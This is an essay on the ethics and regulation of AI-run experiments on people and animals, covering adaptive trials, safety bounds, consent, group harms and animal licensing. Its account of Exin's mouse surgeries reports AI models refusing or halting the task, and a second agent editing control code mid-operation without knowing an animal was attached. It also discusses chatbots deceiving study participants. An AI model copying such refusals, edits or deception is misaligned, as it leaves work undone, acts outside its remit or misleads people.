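According to the FDA draft, the main risk of changing the odds of getting each treatment during a trial is that conditions may change too. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, and 30% of patients recover on either one in the first half of a trial, then 50% in the second half because hospital care has improved. The first 500 patients are split equally, but A happens to be slightly ahead, so 400 of the next 500 get A. By the end, about 42% of A's patients have recovered and 36% of B's, only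 because a larger share of A's patients came after care improved. One solution is to change the odds only once or a few times, analyse each stage separately, and combine the results using weights chosen in advance. An online loop that runs day and night has the same problem if, for example, the people who answer at 3 a.m. differ from those who answer at noon.

### How many people must try something before it counts as safe?

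A committee might let software use a new setting widely only when there is good evidence that the setting harms fewer than 1% of people. If nobody has been harmed so far, the committee can use a simple calculation to judge how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the true chance of harm per person. The chance that n people in a row all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such luck is the 95% upper bound:

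(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A ceiling of 1% therefore requires about 300 people (exactly 299) with none harmed. If one person is harmed, the total rises to 473.

Small rounds provide very little evidence of safety by this standard. If an experiment with 25 participants, like each of AutoCog's, harms nobody, the true risk of harm could still be as high as 11%. That would matter for a drug, but it hardly matters for questions about imaginary products, where there is good reason to expect no harm.

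A closed loop makes the evidence of safety look stronger than it is, because it keeps changing the experiment. Suppose 300 people have taken part without harm, but the software tried 30 settings on ten people each. The 1% bound then applies only to the average risk across the settings. For any single setting, the bound is 26%. Showing that the risk is below 1% for every setting would take about 9,000 people, unless there is reason to think the settings carry similar risks.

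The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a harm. People who close a web page because they are upset may never report their distress, so a committee should ask how the software counts people who leave.

Investigators can learn about a risk this way only by exposing people to it. If a new setting harms 5% of people, the first person harmed will, on average, be about the 20th to try it. Investigators therefore need some reason, from earlier studies or similar settings, to expect the setting to be safe before anyone tries it.

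### Safe exploration

Safe exploration is a way for an algorithm to use the results from similar settings. The investigator supplies at least one setting that is already known to be safe. The algorithm then works outwards from it:

1. It estimates how harmful each setting would be and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. It adds a margin for the uncertainty to get an upper bound on the harm.
3. It considers only settings whose upper bound is below the limit.
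4. It tries one of these, measures the result, and revises all its estimates.

In symbols, the algorithm may try a setting x only if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ L

where μ is the estimated harm, σ is the uncertainty, β sets how cautious to be, and L is the limit that people have chosen. Each result reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings most, so the permitted area grows gradually.

Brain stimulation is a natural use because doctors have to find the right current for each patient by trial and error. In this made-up example, a patient rates side effects from 0 to 10, the limit is 5, and β is 2. The patient has already tried 1 milliamp and was comfortable.

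| Current | Upper bound at first | Upper bound after trying 1.5 milliamps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 milliamps | 2.6 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.4, permitted | 2.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.4, permitted |
| 2.0 milliamps | 3.2 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.2, blocked | 3.6 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.8, permitted |
| 2.5 milliamps | 3.8 + 2 × 2.1 = 8.0, blocked | 4.4 + 2 × 1.2 = 6.8, blocked |

The algorithm's best estimate for 2.5 milliamps is below the limit both times, but it is still not allowed to try that current because the estimate is too uncertain. An ordinary search algorithm, by contrast, often chooses uncertain settings because testing them provides the most information.

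Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *SAFE-OPT*, using rodents with electrodes in their brains. Stimulation above a certain strength made the animals worse at a spatial memory task, and that threshold varied from one animal to another. The researchers tuned the algorithm in a simulation built with data from one group of animals, then compared it on new animals with an ordinary search algorithm that had no safety limit. The safe version found a strong setting that did not impair memory, never chose one above the animal's threshold, and learned about as efficiently as the ordinary one. This is encouraging, but the case was favourable because the algorithm had one main setting to adjust and the harm showed up promptly in a test.

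The method depends on similar settings having similar effects. If harm rises smoothly with current, results at 1.5 milliamps help predict the harm at 2. But if a patient has a seizure above 1.8 milliamps and no symptoms below it, the danger at 2 can't be predicted from the results at 1.5. Allergic reactions are like this too. The method also requires harm to appear before the algorithm chooses the next setting. An algorithm that adjusts a drug dose every day cannot respond in time to liver damage that takes a month to appear.

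Even when the estimates are sound, the margin will sometimes be too small. With β at 2, a setting whose upper bound is exactly at the limit has about a 2% chance of being above it. If the algorithm picks 50 such settings, about one will probably exceed the limit. A committee can ask for a larger β, which makes the search safer but slower. It can also set L well below the level at which anyone would be seriously hurt, so that going slightly over L does little damage.

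An algorithm that learns from many different people may estimate the average harm quite accurately while a few of them are far more sensitive than average. It is safer to start every new person at a mild setting, as a doctor would, even if the algorithm predicts with high confidence that a stronger one is acceptable.

### Consent to an unknown experiment

All these limits concern the size or likelihood of a harm that somebody has decided to measure. They do not address whether participants agreed to the experiment they ended up in. Someone could go through an entirely safe study and still reasonably object that it was not the one they had signed up for.

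A consent form can describe a range. In the noise study, it might state that volunteers will hear noise between the loudness of a quiet library and that of a vacuum cleaner for up to 30 minutes, and that software will choose the level. Volunteers don't need to know the exact number of decibels to agree to this. A description such as "some tasks involving sound" would be too vague, because a volunteer could not tell whether the tasks included a recording of someone screaming.

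Under the Common Rule, people can give broad consent, which lets researchers store their identifiable information or tissue samples and use them in studies that nobody has planned yet. According to the eCFR, an ethics committee must then determine that each later study falls within the scope of that consent. A similar check would suit AI-run experiments. But broad consent covers only stored material, so it is a weak precedent for asking people to agree to unspecified experiments on themselves. A later study of a blood sample might invade the donor's privacy, but it won't frighten or hurt them the way an experiment on them could.

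A stricter test requires the consent form to describe the most unpleasant experiment that the design space allows. If investigators worry that this will scare people away from a study that is nearly always mild, they can explain how likely the worst case is or remove it from the space. If the possibilities are too varied to describe on a page or two, the space is probably too wide for meaningful consent.

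What participants should know may also change during the study. Under the Common Rule, committees must keep records of any significant new findings that investigators give to subjects. In a closed loop, every cycle produces findings and slightly raises or lowers the estimate of harm. The protocol could specify when to revise the consent form, for example when the share of people who leave because of discomfort reaches twice the figure on the form. The software should pause at that point, since the committee has to approve the new text.

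Informed consent is harder to obtain in trials with changing odds. The 900th person in the example above has an 80% chance of getting A and a 20% chance of getting B, and the software has good evidence that B is worse. If the investigator explained this, most people would refuse to risk getting B. The FDA draft recommends keeping participants from learning about interim results and particular adaptations, but it also expects adequate consent forms.

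An honest consent form could explain that the odds will shift towards whichever treatment does better and that participants will not know the odds. People who accept this have agreed to a rule they understand. That seems good enough when getting B means a slightly longer cold. If getting B means a higher chance of dying, the monitoring committee should consider ending the trial once the evidence is strong enough to move the odds to 80/20.

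## Which harms to people count, and how much risk is too much?

A consent form protects only the people who read it, but an experiment can also harm a participant's family, the staff who run the equipment, or members of a group that the results describe. American ethics committees are allowed to consider some of these harms but must ignore others.

### The people an experiment can harm

The Common Rule mainly addresses risks to subjects. It requires institutions to report unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others", and a separate part on pregnancy requires committees to consider the fetus. Otherwise it does not address people who are not in the study. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) makes non-binding recommendations to fill this gap. "Non-subjects" are living people whom research exposes to risk without enrolling them.

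Experiments have harmed people who did not take part in them. From 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because of the Tuskegee study.

The table applies the rules and SACHRP's advice to some made-up AI-run studies.

| Who | Possible harm | May a US ethics committee weigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A chatbot's questions distress them | Yes, it must |
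| Bystanders | Software lowers a dementia patient's dose, and the patient hits a caregiver | Yes, if the risk is more than minimal |
| Laboratory staff | A robot spills an infectious sample | Yes, but specialists should usually handle it |
| Groups the results describe | A system links people from one district with impulsive behaviour | Disputed |
| The wider public | A casino uses the findings to keep people gambling | No |

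SACHRP wants committees to take particular responsibility for people who don't know that research is putting them at risk, because they cannot protect themselves. Readers of a public forum where an AI system is running an experiment are in this position. When the risk is to staff, a committee should notice the danger and alert whoever manages it, such as a biosafety or radiation safety committee.

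To keep the task manageable, SACHRP suggests judging a risk to non-subjects by its probability, its size, whether anyone could foresee it, and how directly the research would cause the harm ("causal proximity"). One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. The results could stigmatise these families directly, so a committee may ask the researchers to change the design or take care over publication. The results might also lead a government to put such families under surveillance, but SACHRP would leave that harm out of the assessment because it would depend on later decisions by other people.

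Groups are the hardest class to define. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) note in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that researchers can create groups through their analysis. An AI system that searches survey answers for patterns might find that left-handed night workers are unusually easy to persuade. These people have no organisation that researchers could consult and probably do not think of themselves as a group, but a marketing company could still use the result against them.

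Refusing to take part does not help either. If one left-handed night worker declines and 50 others agree, the finding still applies to the one who declined. Consent therefore does not protect people from this kind of harm.

### The long-range effects clause

Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule states that a committee "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, to be among the risks for which it is responsible.

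The commission that wrote the Belmont Report debated whether committees should weigh risks from research results, and decided against it. One reason to exclude these risks is that long-range effects are speculative and depend on many later events. Another, presumably, is to stop committees from blocking research because they dislike what it might find. Suppose an AI system plans to test whether children learn as much in classes of 30 as in classes of 20. A committee that could weigh effects on policy might refuse the study because it feared that the answer would be yes and schools would then dismiss teachers. The public would never get the answer, and a few people at one university would in effect have made education policy.

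However, the rule is lopsided. A committee weighs risks to subjects against both benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge. Consent forms must also describe reasonably expected benefits "to the subject or to others", but risks only to the subject. In its October 2022 statement on AI, SACHRP complained that both benefits and harms may fall on everyone, but only the benefits count. This favors AI research, because its most important harms affect groups.

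Suppose an AI system tests which messages best persuade people to change their habits. The committee may count the help the findings could give to smokers who want to quit, but not the help they could give to a casino. It is hard to defend this difference by saying that the committee values knowledge, not its uses, since people usually call such knowledge important because somebody will use it.

The clause also has a wider effect than its wording requires. In its advice on non-subjects, SACHRP treats stigma from published results as a direct harm that committees may consider. But seven months later, it predicted that most committees would read the clause as ruling out protection against group harms from profiling or reinforcing existing bias. A committee could correct this without a change in the law by asking whether publication itself would hurt the group, not what governments or companies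 might do with the results.

Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, go further and argue that the clause unnecessarily restricts committees' moral responsibilities. They write that research often has significant effects on communities and public health, and that committees cannot ignore these effects in good conscience. Carolyn Chapman and colleagues have also called for more attention to group harm, both in committee review and on consent forms. Their article had drawn 15 commentaries and an editorial by the time they replied to their critics in *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025). *Research and Reasons* (2025) defended the clause in the same issue of the journal.

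### The case for a narrow remit

In their editorial, Waeiss and colleagues share the worry about group harms but would not make ethics committees responsible for them. They describe the review system as overworked and underfunded, with inadequately trained committee members who sometimes do not know the rules they apply. They add that there is still no strong evidence that complying with committees protects participants. If committees also had to consider the effects of research on society, researchers might feel even freer to leave ethics to somebody else.

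Complaints about the workload of ethics review are much older than AI. A report by the AAUP, the main association of American professors, records biomedical researchers' objections that review uses scarce resources on minimal-risk studies and that different committees reach inconsistent results. Automation makes the problem worse, because a committee member who could spend an hour thinking about the social effects of one study cannot do so for 300.

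*"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* (2025) argues that the social sciences, unlike medicine, have no shared account of what ultimately counts as a benefit or a harm. Nearly everyone agrees that a heart attack is bad, but people disagree about whether it is bad for a study to reduce voters' trust in their government. A committee's decision on such questions would partly reflect its members' politics.

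According to Waeiss and colleagues, only the United States forbids ethics committees to consider the later consequences of research. Removing the ban might not be enough to make committees consider them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British report based partly on workshops with 42 members of research institutions, found that committees generally examine how researchers will do a study and leave out its broader effects on society. The report recommends that researchers submit statements about those effects, and that committees review high-risk AI research at several stages, such as during data collection and before publication.

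The narrow view is the stronger one for ordinary long-range effects, because committees are bad at predicting them. It is weaker when the harmful use is obvious from the research question. For example, a list of the messages that work best on lonely people would clearly be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has given this work to a separate panel. The Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 and has power because it controls access to money: researchers cannot receive certain AI grants until they complete it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain the procedure:

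1. Applicants attach a short statement of the main risks to society, how they will reduce them, and what they will change in the research design.
2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it wants to support on scientific grounds.
3. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads those proposals. It may suggest further risks, changes or collaborators.
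4. The panel makes a recommendation, and the programme releases the money or, in rare cases, may refuse it.

The panel's instructions describe it as a coach, not a reviewer. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, the leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds the grants, make the final decision.

The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year and held further exchanges with the researchers on all the large ones and 29% of the small ones. Bernstein and colleagues found that all the researchers who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design. The Stanford Daily reported that this second figure was 67% among the 16 projects that the panel had sent back with questions. These results show that researchers tolerate the process and often change something, but not that it prevented any harm,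 which would be very hard to measure.

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. This led the panel to develop its own framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. An ethics committee would probably never have seen this project, because it had no human subjects.

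The review is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and required a one-page ethics and society statement with each proposal, due on August 18, 2026.

The panel's approach would not transfer easily to AI-run experiments. The panel has reviewed an average of around 30 proposals a year, and Waeiss and colleagues (three of whom help to run it) admit that such reviews are hard to expand without turning them into a checklist. An experiment that costs $20 in participant payments does not need a grant, so nobody can withhold one. And when an AI system chooses its own hypotheses, the panel would have to judge their social effects before knowing what they are. It could still review the range of permitted questions, much as an ethics committee can review a design space.

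Both bodies could also overlook risks to bystanders. Ethics and Society Review's instructions assign risks to human subjects during a study to the ethics committee, and risks to society afterwards to the panel. The risk that a patient hits a caregiver during the study fits neither category. A university with both bodies should therefore make the ethics committee responsible, in writing, for risks to bystanders, as SACHRP's advice would suggest.

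### Minimal risk is a threshold, not a ceiling

For participants, the usual standard is minimal risk. The definition covers both the probability and the size of the harm, so a common but trivial harm can count as minimal risk, as can a serious but extremely unlikely one. A study that exceeds this threshold normally goes to full committee review rather than being refused.

The comparison with daily life is imprecise because it depends on the period chosen, which should be similar to the length of the experiment. About 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical year, or roughly 1 in 3 million residents per day. An hour-long experiment with a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would therefore be about 300 times as dangerous as a day of ordinary traffic, which is clearly more than minimal risk. But the risk from traffic over a full year is about 1 in 8,000, so comparing the experiment with a year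 of daily life could make it look acceptable.

The risks of daily life also change. SACHRP expected most AI studies to count as minimal risk because the collection and use of personal data is now part of everyday life. By that reasoning, research participants lose protection whenever companies treat people worse. If most people talk every day to chatbots that flatter them to keep them talking, an experiment that does the same could count as minimal risk. It would be better to compare an experiment's risks with those people reasonably accept than with those they happen to face.

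### Is there a risk that consent cannot justify?

The Nuremberg Code forbids an experiment if there is reason in advance to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps" when the experimenting physicians are also subjects. The exception makes some sense for doctors, who show by taking part that they believe the risk is worth it, but an AI system can't show this in the same way because it has no body to risk.

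Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe, in *Limits to research risks* (2009), argue against setting any limit in advance on the risk to adults who give informed consent. Society allows people to take large risks for others, as firefighters and living kidney donors do, and a study might be important enough to justify similar risks. But they urge caution about a substantial chance of serious harm, because nobody can be sure that a particular study will produce anything useful. Research participants may be harmed for a result that turns out to be wrong, whereas kidney donors usually know who will benefit.

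In *A framework for risk-benefit evaluations in biomedical research* (2011), Annette Rid and David Wendler propose that reviewers compare the risks of each procedure with its possible medical benefits to the participant. Any risk left over is a net risk, which only the study's social value or another part of the study can justify. In an online psychology experiment, participants get no medical benefit, so all the risk is net risk.

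Discussing proposed changes to the Common Rule, Social Science Space (2015) welcomed rules that let people assess risks for themselves, including people whom committees consider vulnerable. It found it odd that bioethicists oppose paternalism among doctors but accept it from ethics committees. This is a fair complaint about committees that refuse to let adults answer embarrassing questions. It is less convincing for serious risks in closed-loop experiments, because participants can assess a risk only if somebody can describe it, and they cannot accept it on behalf of bystanders.

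Miller and Joffe are probably right that no single numerical risk limit suits every study. But their approach requires someone to weigh the value of each experiment against its danger. In a closed loop that runs without human checks, nobody does this when the software decides whether to run an experiment. AI-run experiments therefore need a fixed risk limit, even if research in general does not. The software should not be allowed to exceed that limit to get a more important result, and people who want to raise it can make their case to a committee.

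### Small risks at large scale

Explore Science enrolled 288 people. Suppose a study of that size carries a 1-in-10,000 risk per person of a reaction bad enough to need treatment, such as a severe panic attack. The expected number of cases is 288 divided by 10,000, or about 0.03. Few committees would refuse the study because of that risk. Now suppose an AI system runs many studies like it, with new participants each time.

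| Studies | Participants | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,880 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 100 | 28,800 | 2.9 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 288,000 | 29 | Almost 100% |

Each study would pass on its own, but together they would hurt about 29 people. A human team might need decades to run 1,000 studies. Explore Science's agents took about 30 seconds to set up recruitment for one study, so they could set up recruitment for 1,000 in a little over eight hours.

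The total does not by itself show that anything is wrong. If the knowledge from one study is worth 0.03 cases of harm, then the knowledge from 1,000 equally valuable studies is worth 29. Each participant also faces the same small risk as before. If the harm were death, a literal reader of the Nuremberg Code might object that deaths are now almost certain, but that reading would forbid any large enough trial, however small the risk to each participant.

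Scale also matters because the thousandth study of visual memory will probably teach less than the first, while its participants face the same risk. The same people may take part repeatedly. If 2,880 people filled all 288,000 places, each would take part in 100 studies and have about a 1% chance of a bad reaction. And the studies may share a mistake about the risk, just as Auto-Psych's experiments shared an error in their template.

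A single study is also too small to reveal such a mistake. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, ten times the estimate, there would be a 75% chance that nobody in a study of 288 people would have a bad reaction. Across ten studies of that size, the chance falls to 6%. A committee reviewing all the results together could notice the problem after a few thousand participants, while ten committees reviewing one study each might attribute every case to chance.

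### Judging the study or the whole programme

Committees have good reasons to judge one study at a time. Each participant decides whether to join a single study, and a harmful experiment does not become acceptable because 999 others are harmless. Judging a whole programme means judging a research agenda, which brings back the worries about politics and workload. A company could also spread 1,000 studies over several committees, so that no committee would see all the studies and be able to add up their risks.

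Even so, a committee that considers only single studies gives researchers a reason to split a large risk across several studies. The long-range effects clause doesn't stop committees from adding these risks together, because panic attacks among participants come from doing the research, not from applying its results. Committees already come close to considering the combined risk when they approve one protocol for a series of experiments, as Stanford's did for Auto-Psych.

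Both tests should apply, so that each experiment is acceptable to each participant and the programme has a limit on its total expected harm. With a limit of three expected cases, the system in the example could enrol 30,000 people, enough for about 104 studies. The committee would ask what those studies had found before allowing more. It could also limit how often one person may take part.

### Deception as a harm in itself

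The figures above include only harms that someone could notice. Suppose a chatbot joins an online support group and pretends to be a recently widowed man, to study how people comfort strangers. A woman spends an hour consoling it, feels good about having helped, and never learns the truth. By the usual measures, she has not been harmed.

One view is that the study has harmed her anyway. She gave her time and told a stranger about her own losses because she believed something false, so she never had the chance to decide whether to help with an experiment. That violates respect for persons, the first of the Belmont principles, whether or not she finds out. Manipulation can violate it too, even without a lie. A chatbot that notices someone is lonely and uses this to keep them talking exploits a weakness instead of giving them a reason to continue.

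Deception is also harder to control when an AI system talks with participants. A committee can read a printed questionnaire in advance and see the false statement that everyone will receive, but a chatbot can invent a new falsehood for each person and adjust it according to how they respond. It can do this in thousands of conversations at once. People who discover that many sympathetic strangers were chatbots running experiments may stop trusting real ones.

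The opposing view is that deception is a research method that harms people only if it has bad effects. Psychologists have long misled participants about the purpose of a study because people behave differently when they know it. A defender would say that nobody is worse off if the false belief is trivial and the researchers correct it afterwards. People also encounter flattery and exaggeration every day from advertisers and each other, so a little of either in an experiment looks like minimal risk. And if every false statement counted as a harm, a committee would have to treat a misleading title on a memory test as harming every participant.

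Committees' practice fits neither view perfectly. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a University of Oxford workshop where participants thought existing ethical principles were adequate for AI. The paper mentions deception as one of the usual criteria for classing research as high-risk and sending it to a full committee. Risk of harm to participants is a separate criterion, so committees evidently take deception seriously even when they expect no distress. Some participants also warned committees against being stricter merely because a study uses AI. A human researcher who pretended to be a widower would need the same scrutiny as the chatbot.

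The first view is more persuasive, provided that the harm comes in degrees. A misleading title does very little harm, which a useful result can easily outweigh. A false claim of bereavement does much more, because it relies on the kindness of people who may be grieving themselves. Counting deception as a harm changes the total harm of a study, because it affects everyone it is tried on. In a study of 288 people, the expected number of panic attacks was 0.03, but all 288 people would be deceived.

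Most of the objection to deceiving people in a study disappears if they agree in advance that it may mislead them and that some of their conversation partners may be software, because they have then made a real choice. Requiring this agreement would still allow research on whether people can tell a chatbot from a human, which would be impossible if the chatbot always had to disclose what it was. It would rule out experiments like the University of Zurich's on Reddit, where people did not know they were taking part.

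If a study involves deception, the protocol should list the false statements the system may make, and the system should not be able to add to them. The researchers should also be able to reach every participant afterwards to explain the deception. On a public forum they often cannot, because some people read the messages and leave without replying.

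## What limits apply when the subjects are animals?

Animals cannot consent to an experiment or ask to leave one, so people must set every limit on what an AI system may do to animals. People disagree about what those limits should be, and some think the experiments should not happen at all.

### When is it acceptable to harm animals for science?

Most laws treat an animal experiment as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh the animals' suffering, a judgment called harm-benefit analysis. Scientists must also apply the three Rs, which the British researchers William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means using a method without animals where one exists, reduction means using no more animals than the question needs, and refinement means causing each animal less suffering.

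Rights-based views reject most animal experiments, however useful. The philosopher Tom Regan argued that many animals have lives that matter to them, so nobody may use them merely as a means to someone else's health. No committee would let scientists infect an unwilling person to cure thousands of others, and Regan saw no good reason to treat a mouse differently. Critics usually reply that people can reason and make moral choices, but babies can't, and nobody experiments on them as if they were mice. Rise for Animals' *Non-Animal & Human-Relevant Research News* (2026) takes Regan's side and accuses the research industry of torturing and killing sentient beings. On the rights-based view, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system designs the experiment.

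In *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020), Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia take a middle position. They would allow an experiment only if no other method can answer the question, society can expect a net benefit, and that benefit is worth the harm to the animals. They would also require scientists to avoid unnecessary harm, meet the animals' basic needs and, with rare exceptions, not make any animal suffer severely for long.

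A closed loop needs an upper limit on animals' suffering for the same reason that it needs a fixed limit on risk to people.

### What the law requires of people

The US Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice, rats and birds bred for research, or any cold-blooded animals, even though mice and rats are the most common laboratory mammals. Public Health Service policy covers all vertebrates, but mainly in work that the service funds. A private company that pays for its own experiments on laboratory mice may therefore not need an animal committee under federal law.

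Where the Act applies, the institution must make sure that the people who carry out procedures are properly trained. The University of Arizona (2024) also expects everyone involved in rodent surgery to know the approved procedure and follow all of it. At UC Davis, the principal investigator must make sure that newly arrived rodents get at least three days to settle in before surgery, which limits how fast a closed loop could run.

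EU Directive 2010/63 covers all vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. An authority must weigh the harms and benefits of each project before it starts. Each procedure gets one of four severity classes: non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic), mild, moderate or severe. The directive forbids severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, although a country may provisionally allow it for exceptional scientific reasons. People who design procedures must be trained, have studied a relevant science and know the species.

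A committee should classify the severity of an AI-run experiment by the worst sequence of steps the software could choose, because a step that is mild once, such as a flash of light, may not be mild when repeated two thousand times in a night.

The United Kingdom requires three licences. An establishment licence covers the premises, a project licence covers the programme of work, and a personal licence allows an individual to carry out procedures on animals.

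### What AI systems have done with animals

Automation came to animal research well before AI agents. Scientists who test how mice learn usually carry them from their cages to a separate apparatus, often in the daytime, when mice are least active. According to *Operant House*, this can cause significant stress and make the mice perform worse. Operant House instead lets mice take the tests in their own cages. *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS* describes a similar system, which trains mice without the frequent handling that training used to require.

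These systems are a refinement, but "autonomous" here mostly means that nobody has to be in the room. *Home-Cage Training for Non-Human Primates* describes a marmoset system in which an animal could move to the next step after a set number of trials, or after enough correct answers in recent trials. People wrote those rules in advance. Software makes more of the decisions in closed-loop brain stimulation, such as the rodent study of safe exploration, in which an algorithm picked each setting.

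In October 2026, an AI agent chose a treatment for a mouse with epilepsy and injected it into the animal's brain. WATTBA's *AI-agent kiest gentherapie en voert herseninjectie uit bij levende muis* (2026) gives the fullest account. Exin Therapeutics, a San Francisco startup, gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 a list of 19 possible gene therapies, a motorised surgical rig with cameras, and the goal of reducing seizures. The agent chose a therapy that strengthens the brain's inhibitory signals. It averaged the coordinates in three papers to decide where to put the needle, then injected 250 nanolitres over five minutes, checking the camera 32 times during the procedure.

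A veterinary surgeon opened the skull, closed the wound, approved each irreversible step and held a button that cut power to the motors. The agent had fixed limits, such as a maximum volume, and was not allowed to change the rig's software. Engineers are also working on automating the opening of the skull. In *Computer vision–guided rapid and precise automated cranial microsurgeries in mice*, Navabi, Peters and colleagues describe a machine that opens the mouse skull, which is only about 0.3 millimetres thick and varies with the animal's strain, sex and age.

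Exin repeated the procedure with two other models, using a different mouse for each. EconoTimes' *Exin Compares Three AI-Guided Gene-Therapy Procedures in Mice* (2026) reports that Claude, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 each chose a different part of the brain. The mice were recovering, but Exin had not yet reported any effect on seizures.

La Vie Zine's *Exin Links Claude Opus 5 to Live Mouse Brain* (2026) describes Exin's next experiment, a longer closed loop in which an agent controlled what one mouse saw and heard over three nights. In each cycle, the agent predicted the mouse's response, presented the stimulus, compared the result with the prediction and updated its model. It received brain and muscle signals, movement data and video. On the third night it ran 2,185 trials, or about one every 20 seconds if the session lasted 12 hours.

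According to 新智元's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent also decided which data to collect and how to model the brain. People set safety limits, including a ban on rapid flashes that can trigger seizures, and then left the work to it. The study would be level 4 on the five-level scale, since people set the question and the AI system did the rest of the scientific work. It seems to be the closest anyone has come to a fully AI-run study on a live animal, but people still supplied the mouse, the equipment and the goal. No published study has also left surgery, daily care and killing to machines.

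### Who holds the licence when a machine operates?

When a robot gives an animal an injection, whoever started the AI-controlled rig should hold the personal licence. A very literal reader of British law might conclude that nobody needs one, but it is more sensible to treat the machine as its operator's instrument, as in research on people. The table gives a suggested division of duties.

| Task | Legal requirement | Who should meet it in an AI-run experiment |
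|---|---|---|
| Designing the procedure | EU: training in a relevant science and knowledge of the species | A qualified person who has checked the design and can explain it |
| Carrying it out | UK: personal licence | The person who starts and supervises the machine |
| Running the programme of work | UK: project licence | The person who sets the design space and the number of animals |
| Providing the premises | UK: establishment licence | The holder, who must make sure staff can respond at any hour |

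A surgical licence may not be enough to supervise an AI agent that operates on animals. Partway through Exin's first surgery, the agent briefly lost its connection to the rig. The control software then calculated that one arm had to move to a point 34 millimetres away, although its range was only 30 millimetres. The rig did not move, and the agent refused to try again even after the team reset the zero point. WATTBA reports that the agent was right to refuse, because a software fault had made the rig lose track of its position. A vet trained only in surgery could not have diagnosed this fault, so someone who understands the machine should also be present.

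To repair the fault, the team had a second AI agent change the code without telling it that an operation was in progress. The Arizona rule requires everyone taking part in surgery to know the approved procedure, but this agent did not know an animal was involved. The operation took just over an hour instead of about 45 minutes, and the mouse recovered. An animal committee should forbid changes to the control software while an animal is attached, or at least require testing them on an empty rig first.

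The choice of model also limited the experiment to some extent. APPSO's *Claude给活鼠做了场脑部手术，Opus 5.5却不肯动手* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 would not run at all once it detected that the task involved a living organism. Claude Opus 5 simulated the whole operation but stopped before the real one. It explained that its output might be interrupted while the needle was in the brain, and that it was better not to start an operation it could not finish. The team then used Sonnet 5. Refusing before surgery protects an animal only until the researchers find a model that will operate, and refusing partway through can put the animal at risk. A committee should therefore ask who will take over by hand if the software stops.

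Exin's animal facilities are in Manila, according to APPSO. If a company writes the software in one country and keeps its animals in another, the licensing rules of the country where the animals are kept will usually apply.

### How many animals would a closed loop use?

Suppose an AI system compares a treated group with an untreated group in each cycle. The number of animals needed per group is roughly

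n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference the experiment should be able to detect, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much animals normally vary. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With d equal to 1, n is about 16, so each cycle uses 32 animals and ten cycles use 320.

A sequential design can reduce the number of animals used. The system tests nine animals per group and stops if the difference is already clear or if the treated animals are doing no better than the others. Otherwise it tests nine more per group. Because the system analyzes the results twice, it must use a stricter significance threshold each time, about 3% instead of 5%.

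| Plan | Animals |
|---|---|
| Ten cycles, fixed size | 320 |
| Ten cycles, with a check halfway through each | About 270 on average, 360 at most |
| Ten cycles, of which simulation makes six unnecessary | 128 |
| 100 cycles, with a check halfway through each | About 2,700 on average |

How much simulation spares animals depends on how good the simulation is and whether the system skips any real experiments as a result. Exin's agent simulated every trial but still ran every one on the mouse.

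Faster experiments could easily cancel out these reductions in animal use. *New AI Tool Could Reduce Animal Experiments by Up to 50%* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) reports on a generative AI system that might halve the number of animals used in preclinical research. Even if it halved the number used in each experiment, the total would rise if laboratories ran more than twice as many experiments. *Fewer lab animals, better drugs* (Jackson, 2026) describes software from the Seattle company ModernVivo that draws on millions of published animal studies to help people design new ones. The company says that a literature review that once took customers a month now takes as little as an hour. If a study used to take a month to design and three months to run, a laboratory could now do four a year instead of three. At 32 animals per study, it would use 128 a year instead of 96, and better design would have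 to cut each study to 24 animals to keep the total at 96.

Later cycles may also need more animals than early ones. As a system narrows its search for the best treatment, the remaining candidates become more alike, and detecting half the difference takes four times as many animals. If none of the treatments works, ten cycles have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the total number of animals should also allow for a confirming experiment.

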